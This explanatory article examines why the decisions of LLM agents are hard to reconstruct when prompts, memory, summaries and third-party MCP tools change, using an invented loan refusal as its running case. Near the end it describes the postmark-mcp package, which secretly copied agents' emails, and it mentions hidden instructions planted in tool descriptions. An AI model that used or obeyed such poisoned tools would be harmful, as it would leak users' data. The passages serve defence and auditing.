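# Tracing and explaining the decisions of LLM agents that use changing prompts and third-party tools

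## What is an LLM agent, and what would it mean to trace its decision?

An LLM agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps using a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text in response to text. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message. The program performs the action and gives the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, and make or help make decisions about people.

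Several organisations can be involved in one such decision. The operator is the organisation that uses the agent and is accountable for the agent's decisions. The model provider trains the model and usually hosts it. Other companies may run the tools that the agent calls, which makes them third-party tools for the operator. When somebody questions a decision months later, the operator has to find out what the agent did, and then why. These are separate problems, although the literature often treats them together.

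### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, works in a loop. The agent builds the user's request into a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model, which generates a response. If the response is a request to use a tool, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the response is a final answer.

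One execution of the agent, from the request to the final result, is a run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence:

s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, … and so on to the final state.

Here s is the agent's state at a given step, a is the action it takes (including tool calls), and o is the observation it gets back. In an LLM agent, most of the state is text. The model's weights don't change during a run, and the model usually retains nothing between queries, so anything specific to the case must be in the text it receives at that step. Tracing a run therefore largely means recovering that text for every step. The recorded steps, with their inputs and outputs, make up the trace.

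In an invented example, a consumer lender's agent receives an application for a €12,000 loan on 3 March. Its prompt, version 41, contains a rule to refuse any loan whose monthly repayments exceed 35% of monthly income. In state s₀, the model has the prompt and the application. Action a₀ is a call to an income-checking tool that another company runs, and observation o₀ is the result, a monthly income of €2,140. State s₁ is s₀ plus the call and its result. Repayments would be €770 a month, or 36.0% of income, and action a₁ is a refusal. At that income, the rule allows repayments of up to €749 a month, €21 less than this loan requires.

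Chaduvula and colleagues define success and failure over the whole sequence, and the loan case shows why. The refusal at a₁ follows correctly from s₁, but the decision was still wrong if the income figure was wrong.

### What the model reads, and who writes it

An agent's prompt has several layers. According to InfoQ (2026), an online magazine for software developers, Codex's prompt begins with a system message containing general rules, such as coding standards, and a list of available tools. The input follows, and includes the user's message, details of the local computer and AGENTS.md, a file where a project's developers leave directions for agents. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* adds skills, packages of instructions, documentation and scripts that the model can load when they seem relevant to the task. Agents outside programming have much the same layers, often with stored memory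 and retrieved documents.

| Prompt layer | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| System message | The operator's staff, sometimes with additions from the model provider or the maker of the agent software |
| Standing files and skills | The operator's teams, or outside authors whose skills the operator installs |
| Tool names, descriptions and parameters | Whoever runs the tool |
| Stored memory | Usually the agent itself, in earlier runs |
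| Retrieved documents | Anyone: employees, customers, authors of web pages |
| Environment details, such as the date | The software around the model |
| The request | A customer, an employee or another program |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Whoever runs the tool |

In the loan run, the lender wrote the 35% rule, the applicant wrote the application, and the income company supplied its tool's description and the figure of €2,140. The lender is accountable for a decision that rests partly on text it did not write. The layers can also change during a run, because skills load on demand and tool results accumulate, so a copy of the opening prompt records only s₀.

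A tool is a function that the program around the model can run. The model requests a call by writing a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments, and the program passes this on and brings back the reply. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for connecting AI applications, the clients, to servers that offer data and tools. A client gets the list of tools from a server, gives their descriptions to the model, and sends the model's calls to the server.

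The announcement of the protocol's current version by Model Context Protocol (2026) includes an example request with the method "tools/call", the tool name "search", and a single argument, "otters", along with the protocol version and the client's name and version. Since July 2026 every request has carried these details itself, because the protocol no longer has sessions, so anyone reading a log can interpret a single request without the history of the connection. A server may still keep something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, but it has to return an explicit identifier that the model passes back. The trace then contains the identifier but not the contents of the basket. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit purposes.

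### Traceability, explainability and their neighbours

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, versions and steps produced a decision. The word is older than AI, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a definition from the software-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the degree to which one can establish a relationship between such things as requirements, system elements and tasks. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent that can handle files and send messages, says that a reconstruction of an agent's decision should cover the relevant inputs, intermediate decisions, memory use and tool calls.

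Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires much more. It says one must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. This definition includes part of the explanation, which suits Kroll's aim of making accountability practical for computing systems in general. For a single decision by an agent, it seems better to separate tracing from explanation, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does for machine learning, because an operator can easily have one without the other. Kroll is still right that purpose matters. If a record contains the 35% rule, a regulator would probably also want it to show who set the rule and why.

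A hypothetical scenario in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows how much information is needed to reconstruct a decision. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage product, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live in that channel at the time, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, which customers the release had reached, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often investigators fail to find what they need.

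Explainability and interpretability both concern the reasons for a decision. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand a model's internal mechanisms. Interpretability mainly serves developers, researchers and auditors. The paper defines explainability as the capacity to give reasons for an output in terms that mean something to the people it affects. The loan applicant needs an explanation such as "Your repayments would take 36.0% of your income, and our limit was 35%", because a chart of activity inside the neural network would not explain the decision to them. An explanation can meet this definition without giving the real reason, so researchers also ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually determined the decision.

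Raza and colleagues describe auditability as support for verification and accountability. It differs from traceability mostly in who can do the checking. The lender's engineers might reconstruct the March run from their own files and memories, but the run is auditable only if someone outside the team can test that account against evidence.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) shift the focus from the model to the whole decision process. They take automated decision-making to include what people do before and after the model produces its output, within organisations that shape their choices. An explanation of the model leaves most of this out, so they break the process into technical and organisational elements and ask which records each element should produce. A process is reviewable when an outsider can assess it from those records.

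*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues), a later paper with two of the same authors, distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it functioned, from records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. In the loan case, the text of prompt version 41 and the reply of €2,140 are records from the system, while the approval of the 35% limit and the lender's assessment of the income company are records about it. A trace of the run holds only records from the system, so a run can be perfectly traceable even if nobody can review the process it belongs to.

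### Why feature scores do not explain a run

Most established methods for explaining AI decisions address the narrower question of which features of one input moved one output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, fits a simple model to the results, and uses the simple model's coefficients as scores for the features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a scoring method from game theory, in which a feature's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be supplied to the model. For example, a conventional credit model might put the risk of default at 10% with no information about the applicant, 16% with income alone, 12% with loan size alone, and 20% with both. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it scores 7. Loan size adds 2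 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it scores 3. The two scores add up to the full rise from 10% to 20%.

Both methods assume a fixed function, y = f(x), and a single input x. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that people ask different questions about agents, namely why the agent chose a tool, gave up a strategy, carried a wrong value forward or failed to recover from an error. If an analyst applied SHAP to the last step of the loan run, the figure 2,140 and the 35% limit would presumably receive high scores. Those scores would be correct but of little use to an applicant who disputes the income figure, because that figure entered the run one step earlier, through a tool call that the scores do not cover.

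Chaduvula and colleagues argue that feature scores for a single step can still be informative if they come with a list of the actions available to the agent, the state in which it chose, and a method for combining the steps into one account. In their experiment, feature scores identified behaviours associated with success across many runs, but did not reliably locate the fault in a particular failed run.

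In principle, one could treat the entire run as the function and score the prompt layers instead of the words. With eight layers, an exact calculation needs the outcome for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of layers present and absent. Each combination needs at least one fresh run, and in practice several, because the model's choice of words involves chance. The income tool would have to return the same reply in every run as it did on 3 March. It is also unclear what a lending agent should do with its instructions removed, so the scores have no sensible baseline.

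### A trace without a reason, and a reason without a trace

Suppose the lender had instructed the model in its prompt to refuse applicants who would struggle to repay, without giving a percentage, and had kept every word the model read and wrote. An investigator could trace the whole run and still be unable to explain the refusal, because the record might not show whether the income, the size of the loan or some remark in the application had been decisive.

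*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. For example, a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a similar gap between levels of record-keeping. At level L1, an auditor can recover the steps and their order, which most monitoring software already allows, according to the paper. The auditor can determine which component caused the result only at L2, by re-executing a chosen step with a different action while holding the chance elements in the rest of the run fixed.

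Suppose again that the agent applied the 35% rule when it refused the loan, but that the lender kept only the refusal letter, which gives the reason that repayments were too high relative to income. In September the applicant asks why the lender refused the loan. The letter's explanation happens to be true, but the prompt is now version 58, with a limit of 40%, and the income tool now returns €2,310 for the same person. An employee who runs the old application through the current agent can expect an approval.

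| Limit in the prompt | Income from the tool | Repayments as a share of income | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (version 41) | €2,140 (March) | 36.0% | Refuse |
| 35% (version 41) | €2,310 (September) | 33.3% | No refusal |
| 40% (version 58) | €2,140 (March) | 36.0% | No refusal |
| 40% (version 58) | €2,310 (September) | 33.3% | No refusal |

Either change alone reverses the outcome, because the refusal follows only from the March limit and the March income figure together. If the lender has kept neither, it cannot confirm its own letter.

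## Why do changing prompts make a past decision hard to trace?

The lender in the loan example could not confirm its own refusal letter, partly because it had not kept the rule that applied in March. Saving every version of the prompt is only a partial remedy, because the stored prompt is usually a template that a program uses to build a longer text for each call.

### How a program builds the text for one call

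Suppose the lender's staff wrote version 41 as a template, with a placeholder where the limit goes. Before each call, the program works through steps like these:

| Step | What it adds in the loan run | What the lender still has if it saved only the template |
|---|---|---|
| Load the template and choose its optional blocks | "Refuse if repayments exceed {max_share} of income", and a block for existing customers | The wording, but not which blocks the program included |
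| Fill in the variables | 35%, the date, the applicant's details | The names of the placeholders |
| Retrieve passages | Two paragraphs from the lender's policy manual | Nothing, and the same search may find other paragraphs once the manual changes |
| Add stored memory | A note from a January run about seasonal workers | Nothing, and the agent may have rewritten the note since |
| Add tool descriptions | The income company's account of its tool | Nothing |
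| Add earlier steps of the run | The reply of €2,140, in full or in summary | Nothing |
| Add the model provider's own text | General rules that the lender may be unable to see | Nothing |

Even when a prompt template is public, the final text can be uncertain. xAI publishes the prompts for its chatbot Grok in Jinja, a language for writing templates. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a translated reprint on a Chinese cloud company's website, includes a line about searching the web that is left out when search is disabled, and lines about past conversations that appear only when memory is on. Two people using Grok on the same day could therefore get answers based on different texts from the same template. The model provider can also add text to the prompt. According to ZenML, which summarises OpenAI's description of its agent Codex, the provider's server puts a system message that it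 controls before the tool definitions and instructions that Codex sends. An operator's log of everything it sent could therefore be missing the start of the prompt.

If the template has two optional blocks, the limit has had three values this year and the memory file has had five states, the saved template could have produced 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 different texts, not counting variations in the retrieved passages. Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare old and new prompts from 101 open-source projects. Many prompts contained variables that the program filled in from user input, databases or outside services, and many projects had no tests for the parts that used a model. They could run tests from only 7 of the 101 projects.

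### What a summary leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, and a long run eventually exceeds that limit, so agent software deletes or summarises earlier material. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes functions that clear old tool results and old "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also have the model summarise the whole history. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of the company's advice, explains that the summary keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool outputs. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently.

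The model has to decide what is redundant before anyone knows what later steps will need. In a longer version of the loan run, the income tool might return an average income of €2,140 and a note that one of three payslips is missing. The model might summarize this as "Income verified: €2,140". When the agent later decides whether to refuse the loan or ask for more documents, it relies on the word "verified", which was not in the tool's output.

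Even with a full log of tool replies, an investigator could easily assume that the payslip warning was still in the model's context when the model refused. The investigator also needs the summary and the step at which it replaced the original reply. The system has to save the summary when the model writes it, because the model may word it differently if asked to summarize the reply again. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version that includes an encrypted payload carrying the model's internal state. An operator can presumably store this payload but not read it.

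A summary can also lose far more than intended. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had a model rewrite its accumulated notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same model reached without notes. This is a single case on one benchmark, but it involved an ordinary rewriting instruction and no software fault.

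Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a bug that removed an agent's earlier reasoning from its prompt. On 26 March, the company began clearing old thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but it did so at every later turn, and the agent went on working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it. Someone investigating one of those odd tool calls would have had to know that the reasoning behind the previous step was no longer in the prompt.

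### Edits by the operator's staff

Commit messages often don't explain staff edits to prompts, though these edits should be the easiest to trace. Many teams keep prompts with their program code, in a system that records every change as a commit with a date, an author and a message. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commits that changed prompts and found that only 204 messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt at all. Of these, 142 were general, such as "Update prompts", which leaves 62, or about 7% of the total, with any detail about what had changed or why.

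Those older figures cover prompts inside program code. Developers have since moved many instructions into separate files for agents, which they revise often. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that, of 2,303 such files, between 59% and 67%, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit. The median gap between commits was about one day for Claude Code and Codex files and about three days for GitHub Copilot files. In a sample of 100 later commits, 92 added, corrected or deleted instructions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) mentions an extreme case, a project that changed its AGENTS.md file 49 times in 19 days.

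Skills seem to change in bursts. For *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills from GitHub with 750,898 commits. They found that 83.1% of successive revisions came within a week of each other, and that 4% of the skills had more than 20 revisions. These numbers describe maintained skills, because they had excluded skills with three commits or fewer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a broader sample in *Agent Skill Evolution* and found more than one version for 40% of skill files, which they consider a lower bound. Of the revisions they compared, 55% changed a rule or a procedure.

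The reasons for these edits remain hard to recover. Huang and colleagues sorted the changes by motive and found that about half were meant to improve something that already worked. But a language model inferred those motives from the commit message and the edited lines. Its labels matched human labels 84% of the time, and the human labels were also inferences. All of this evidence comes from public software projects, and a bank may document its prompts better or worse.

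An edit can also bypass the record. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not publish the text of the change or name the person responsible. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI had blamed another incident that February on an employee's unapproved prompt change.

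xAI's published prompts for Grok proved to be an incomplete record. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison looked for this text in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An investigator needs to know which prompt the model received, but a repository like this shows only what the company chose to publish.

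### Edits by suppliers

A company that uses Claude Code as its agent can control its own instruction files, but Anthropic writes the system prompt and decides when to change it. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to make a verbose new model briefer. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

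This was one of three changes behind the complaints. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April, and the bug that deleted old thinking was live from 26 March to 10 April. Without any change to the customer's own code or instructions, an agent could have run with reduced reasoning and the bug on 1 April, the length limit on 17 April, and none of the three on 21 April. Anthropic itself found the pattern confusing, because each change affected different users at different times and the complaints at first resembled normal variation in feedback.

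An operator in this position should record at least the version number of the supplier's software for every run. It could then match a run against a later disclosure like Anthropic's, but it would still depend on the supplier to disclose the change.

### Memory and skills that the agent writes itself

Many agents keep notes between runs, and a note from one case can affect a decision about somebody else. In the loan example, the January note might read "Income tool understates seasonal workers; ask for a tax return". The agent wrote it after a single application and no employee approved it. By September, the agent may have merged it with other notes or deleted it. To trace the note's influence on the March refusal, the lender would need its wording on 3 March, the run in which the agent wrote it, and the evidence the agent had at the time.

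The design of the memory affects how much of this survives. After observing the collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122, Zhang and colleagues built a system that never rewrites its notes as a whole. One component attempts the tasks, another draws lessons from the results, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the existing notes. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. An investigator could therefore follow a particular entry over time, which is impossible if a model rewrites everything at each step. The counters are less useful for a single decision, because a count of twelve helpful marks does not identify the twelve runs or show whether the entry was correct in any of them.

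Agents also write instructions that look like staff edits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or bot on 37.6% of the commits that revised a skill, about the same share as for other commits in those projects. An employee may have read each of these revisions before accepting it, but the signature doesn't show whether anyone did. Knowing which version of a skill was installed on 3 March also doesn't establish that the agent read it, because the model normally receives only the skill's name and description until it loads the rest.

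### How an optimiser writes a prompt

Some operators no longer write the whole prompt themselves, and use a program that searches for wording that scores well on test cases. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, is one such optimiser. It needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a way to score the results, and a limit on how many trials to run. The model's weights stay fixed. The search goes as follows:

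1. Score the starting prompt on each task in a validation set. This prompt is the first candidate.
2. Choose a candidate to improve. GEPA looks for candidates that achieve the best score on at least one task, and discards any that another candidate matches or beats everywhere.
3. Run the chosen candidate on a few training tasks, and collect its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
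4. Give all this to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better instruction.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score has not improved, discard it.
6. Otherwise, add the new prompt to the candidates, record which candidate it came from, and score it on the whole validation set.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average score.

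As an example of step 2, suppose prompt A succeeds on validation tasks 1 and 3, prompt B on task 2 only, and prompt C on task 1 only. GEPA discards C because A does at least as well on every task and better on task 3. A is then best on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B has a lower average than A, but it stays in the search because it succeeds on task 2, where A fails.

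The resulting prompts can be long and specific. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, Agrawal and colleagues began with a one-sentence prompt asking the model to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA turned it into a page of advice. It includes an instruction to target the wider region when the question concerns that region but the summary gives only the population of a small parish, for example with the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Someone who reads only the finished prompt can guess that this instruction came from a failed training task, but cannot tell which one, or whether the instruction helped.

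GEPA can produce a better record than this if the operator turns on a setting called track_stats. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the documentation for a widely available version, the program then keeps every candidate, its parents and its score on each example. The setting is off by default, and the saved program includes the winning instructions but not the history that led to them. An operator who accepts the defaults therefore has no record of where each line of the prompt came from.

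With the full history, an investigator could find where a line first appeared by comparing each prompt with its parent. The scores would show that the prompt containing the line did better than the one before it. But the language model in step 4 often adds several lines at once, and each score is for the whole prompt. GEPA can also merge two successful candidates, so a prompt can have two parents. The history fields that DSPy lists do not include the feedback that led to the rewrite, so an operator who wants to know why a line exists would have to save that feedback and the failed tasks separately. Even then, the operator would only know what led the optimiser to propose the line. The line may have improved the score for a different reason, or may not have improved it at all.

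### How much a small edit can change

These changes matter because even small edits can have a large effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured this using real skill revisions that had added a rule, such as an instruction to run a certain command. They wrote requests for which the rule was relevant and compared answers under the old and new versions. Across 16 open models, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 25% to 66%. One revision to a skill for organising notes told the agent to read a particular index file. None of 80 answers mentioned the file under the old version, and 43 did under the new one.

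A revision usually changes several lines, so the researchers also tested adding only the new rule to the old text. This produced about two thirds of the full effect. Adding unrelated text of similar length had no detectable effect, and revisions that changed only explanations or examples changed compliance with existing rules by less than two percentage points. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how much an edit matters.

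The effects were smaller when agents carried out tasks in a test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from taking the required action in 62% of runs to 81%. When agents had to decide whether to open the skill, they kept about half of the gain on average. Models also used a new rule's command or file name 2 to 6 percentage points more often on requests that did not need the rule. Most of the models in the study were small, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current agents. But Anthropic's length limit shows that a single line can affect those agents too.

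### What a version number identifies

The usual answer to these problems is prompt versioning, which means managing prompts the way programmers manage code. Each change gets a version number, a date and an author, and a colleague reviews it before it goes live. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) recommends detailed changelogs, a statement of which models and software a prompt works with, and automatic comparison of versions. Commercial tools offer some of these features. For example, Mayerhofer announced in *Commit Messages on Prompt Versions* (January 2025) that users of the prompt-management tool Langfuse could attach a message to each new version to explain what changed.

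When a supplier publishes its prompts, a version history can be built afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, converted Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude chat service into a history in git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Anyone can look up the dates between which a given line appeared. The history does not include the reasons for the changes, or the prompts that other companies write for agents built on Claude.

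Many systems also store a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. In practice, even a one-character change produces a different code, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same text. A hash of the template confirms only that the template was version 41, but with a hash of the complete text sent to the model, the lender could test the 60 possible texts from the earlier example and find the one that matches. Nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash, so if the lender has lost the January note or a retrieved paragraph, the hash can only confirm that something is missing. Keeping the complete text of every call avoids this problem but requires storing a great deal of text, some of it personal data.

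Even a complete and correctly numbered text does not show what effect it had. Huang and colleagues used two automatic risk scanners to check 876 commits that developers made to improve a skill's security. The number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the commits according to one scanner and 10.8% according to the other. After most commits it stayed the same, and after some it rose. The scanners may have missed real improvements, but a commit message such as "improve security" is weak evidence that the edit did so.

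Prompts can also contradict themselves. Tafreshipour and colleagues describe a developer who edited an instruction to write code in chunks, reducing the chunk size from 400 lines to 150, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end. An investigator can use the version history to find who wrote each line and when, but cannot determine from the text alone which of the two instructions the model followed.

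After the April incident, Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, continue to measure the effect of individual lines, and release risky changes gradually. Tests like these measure average effects over many tasks, but the loan applicant wants to know why one application was refused. Version 41 may have contained the 35% rule, a general instruction to be cautious and the January note about seasonal workers, and any of them could have led to the refusal. To find out which did, the lender would have to rerun the case with one of them removed.

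## What do third-party tools hide from the agent's operator?

To rerun the March case, the lender would also need the income tool, which another company controls, to return the same result as it did in March. The lender can save every message between its agent and the tool, but those messages don't show how the tool produced €2,140.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the income company offers its tool through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the messages. The lender's program first sends a "tools/list" request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Here the name might be "check_income", the description "Returns an applicant's monthly income", and the only argument an applicant number. The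 lender can store these definitions, but it can't see the lists that other customers get, which may differ because a server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions.

The list comes with a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example, during which the program can reuse its saved copy. The model may therefore be reading a description that the supplier has already replaced. So an investigator needs the definition that went into the prompt, which may differ from the one the server offered at the time of the call.

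The model chooses the tool based on its description, without access to the code. The lender can see the exact arguments in the "tools/call" request, but not how the server interprets them or what it assumes about anything the model left out.

If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the operator sees nothing more until the reply arrives. Before then, the server might search a payroll database, query another company's service, or have a language model read scanned payslips. MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from the client's model through the operator's software. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version deprecates sampling and advises developers to connect directly to a model provider. If a supplier does this, the operator can't see the supplier's model or prompt, and the provider may later change the model.

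The reply contains text, and sometimes values in a fixed structure. If the supplier has published an output schema, the lender's program can check the reply against it. This would catch a missing figure but not an incorrect one, since both €2,310 and €2,140 would pass. The lender can again record the model's next action in full.

Suppose the applicant's last three payslips in March were for €2,050, €2,060 and €2,310. Their average matches the March figure of €2,140, and the latest payslip matches the September figure of €2,310. The lender can't tell from the two replies whether the income company switched from the average to the latest payslip or the applicant had a pay rise.

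| What changes | Example in the income tool | What a full log on the lender's side would show |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Monthly income" becomes "current monthly income" | The new wording |
| Argument format | A new optional argument sets the number of payslips | The new format, but not necessarily the value the server assumes if the model omits it |
| Behaviour | The server uses the latest payslip instead of an average | Only a different figure |
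| Data | The applicant's employer files a new payslip | Only a different figure |
| Model inside the tool | A new model reads a blurred digit differently | Only a different figure |

### Versions, identity and logging in the protocol

MCP's version numbers identify the protocol, not the tools, and a tool definition has no version field. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* explains that each version number is the date of the protocol's last change that broke compatibility. A server should report the name and version of its own software with each result, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this information and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. It is still worth logging, because if the software version differs between March and September, the lender at least knows that the supplier released something in between. An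 unchanged version is little evidence that the tool stayed the same.

Servers that support change notices should send one when their list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. If a tool switched from using the average payslip to using the latest one, the server would not send a notice, because the list stays the same.

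The July version also deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to clients, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. The recommended replacement for remote servers is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. The specification now documents how a request can carry an OpenTelemetry identifier, so that two companies can match their records of the same call. The identifier is useful only if the supplier kept a record and is willing to share it.

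Many systems may not have these features yet. In the official TypeScript library, developers must opt in to the new version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The investigator should check which protocol version each logged call used before drawing conclusions from a missing field.

### How often tools change

The official MCP registry is a public directory where a client can look up a server by name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records that the registry held in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. Most silent changes were to the description and could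 be as harmless as a corrected typo, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, and points out that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days and found less change. Only 11.9% of entries changed at all within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out every server with a single version. When those servers are included, the share that changed is 21%, close to the 19% that Bharti measured over 89 days, although the studies covered different periods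 and counted somewhat different fields.

Neither study covers the text that the model reads. The registry's description is a blurb of at most 100 characters, and none of its version records contains a tool definition. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the tools themselves, in 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The paper also reports weekly tests of a separate group of remote servers, in which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over three months. An operator investigating a decision six months later may well find that the tool no longer works.

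Liu and colleagues then measured how such changes affect agents. The old versions of the tools often failed because other software they depended on had changed, so the researchers had a language model make realistic edits to working tools. One edit gave a tool for finding train tickets a minimum-price argument and a longer explanation of station codes. On the edited tools, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, though newer models may cope better. Removing redundant tools made little difference, but adding or modifying tools led to more errors in planning and reasoning.

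Changes in behaviour are harder to study, because someone has to call the tools repeatedly. *ProbeID* (2026) ran 18 servers on an isolated machine and sent test requests to 59 read-only tools, repeating each request three times to measure its normal variation. After 24 hours, the answers from 4 of the 59 tools differed by more than that variation. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers should change. This was a small sample over a single day, so it is weak evidence of how often suppliers alter their code. But it shows that the same version of a tool can give different answers on different days, as the income tool would after a new payslip.

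None of these studies measured how often a description stops matching the code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which assessed the quality of tool descriptions on five public platforms, could not detect descriptions that were accurate when written but became inaccurate after a code update. It called for a study that tracks descriptions over time.

### A tool that turned malicious

In September 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then made version 1.0.16 secretly copy users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, identifies the same version. Koi, the security company that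 discovered the change, found that it was one added line.

Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but the timeline from Snyk, another security company, suggests that it was harmless for a much shorter time than this implies. The first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so all 15 harmless versions were released within about two days. By 25 September the package was no longer on npm.

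An agent's log of these calls would presumably have looked normal. The model called the tool to send a message to the right person, and the tool sent it. The package's code added the hidden copy after the agent made the call. Because users installed the package on their own machines, a careful reader of its code could have found the extra line, which would have been impossible with a remote server. Anyone investigating now would need a saved copy of the package.

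Most changes to tools are probably ordinary maintenance rather than attacks like this one. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for another much-discussed attack, hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found none, although the search could have missed disguised ones. Maintenance causes the same difficulty for anyone reconstructing a decision, because a well-meant change of method also alters the result without being recorded in the operator's log.

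### Why the log shows only the last caller

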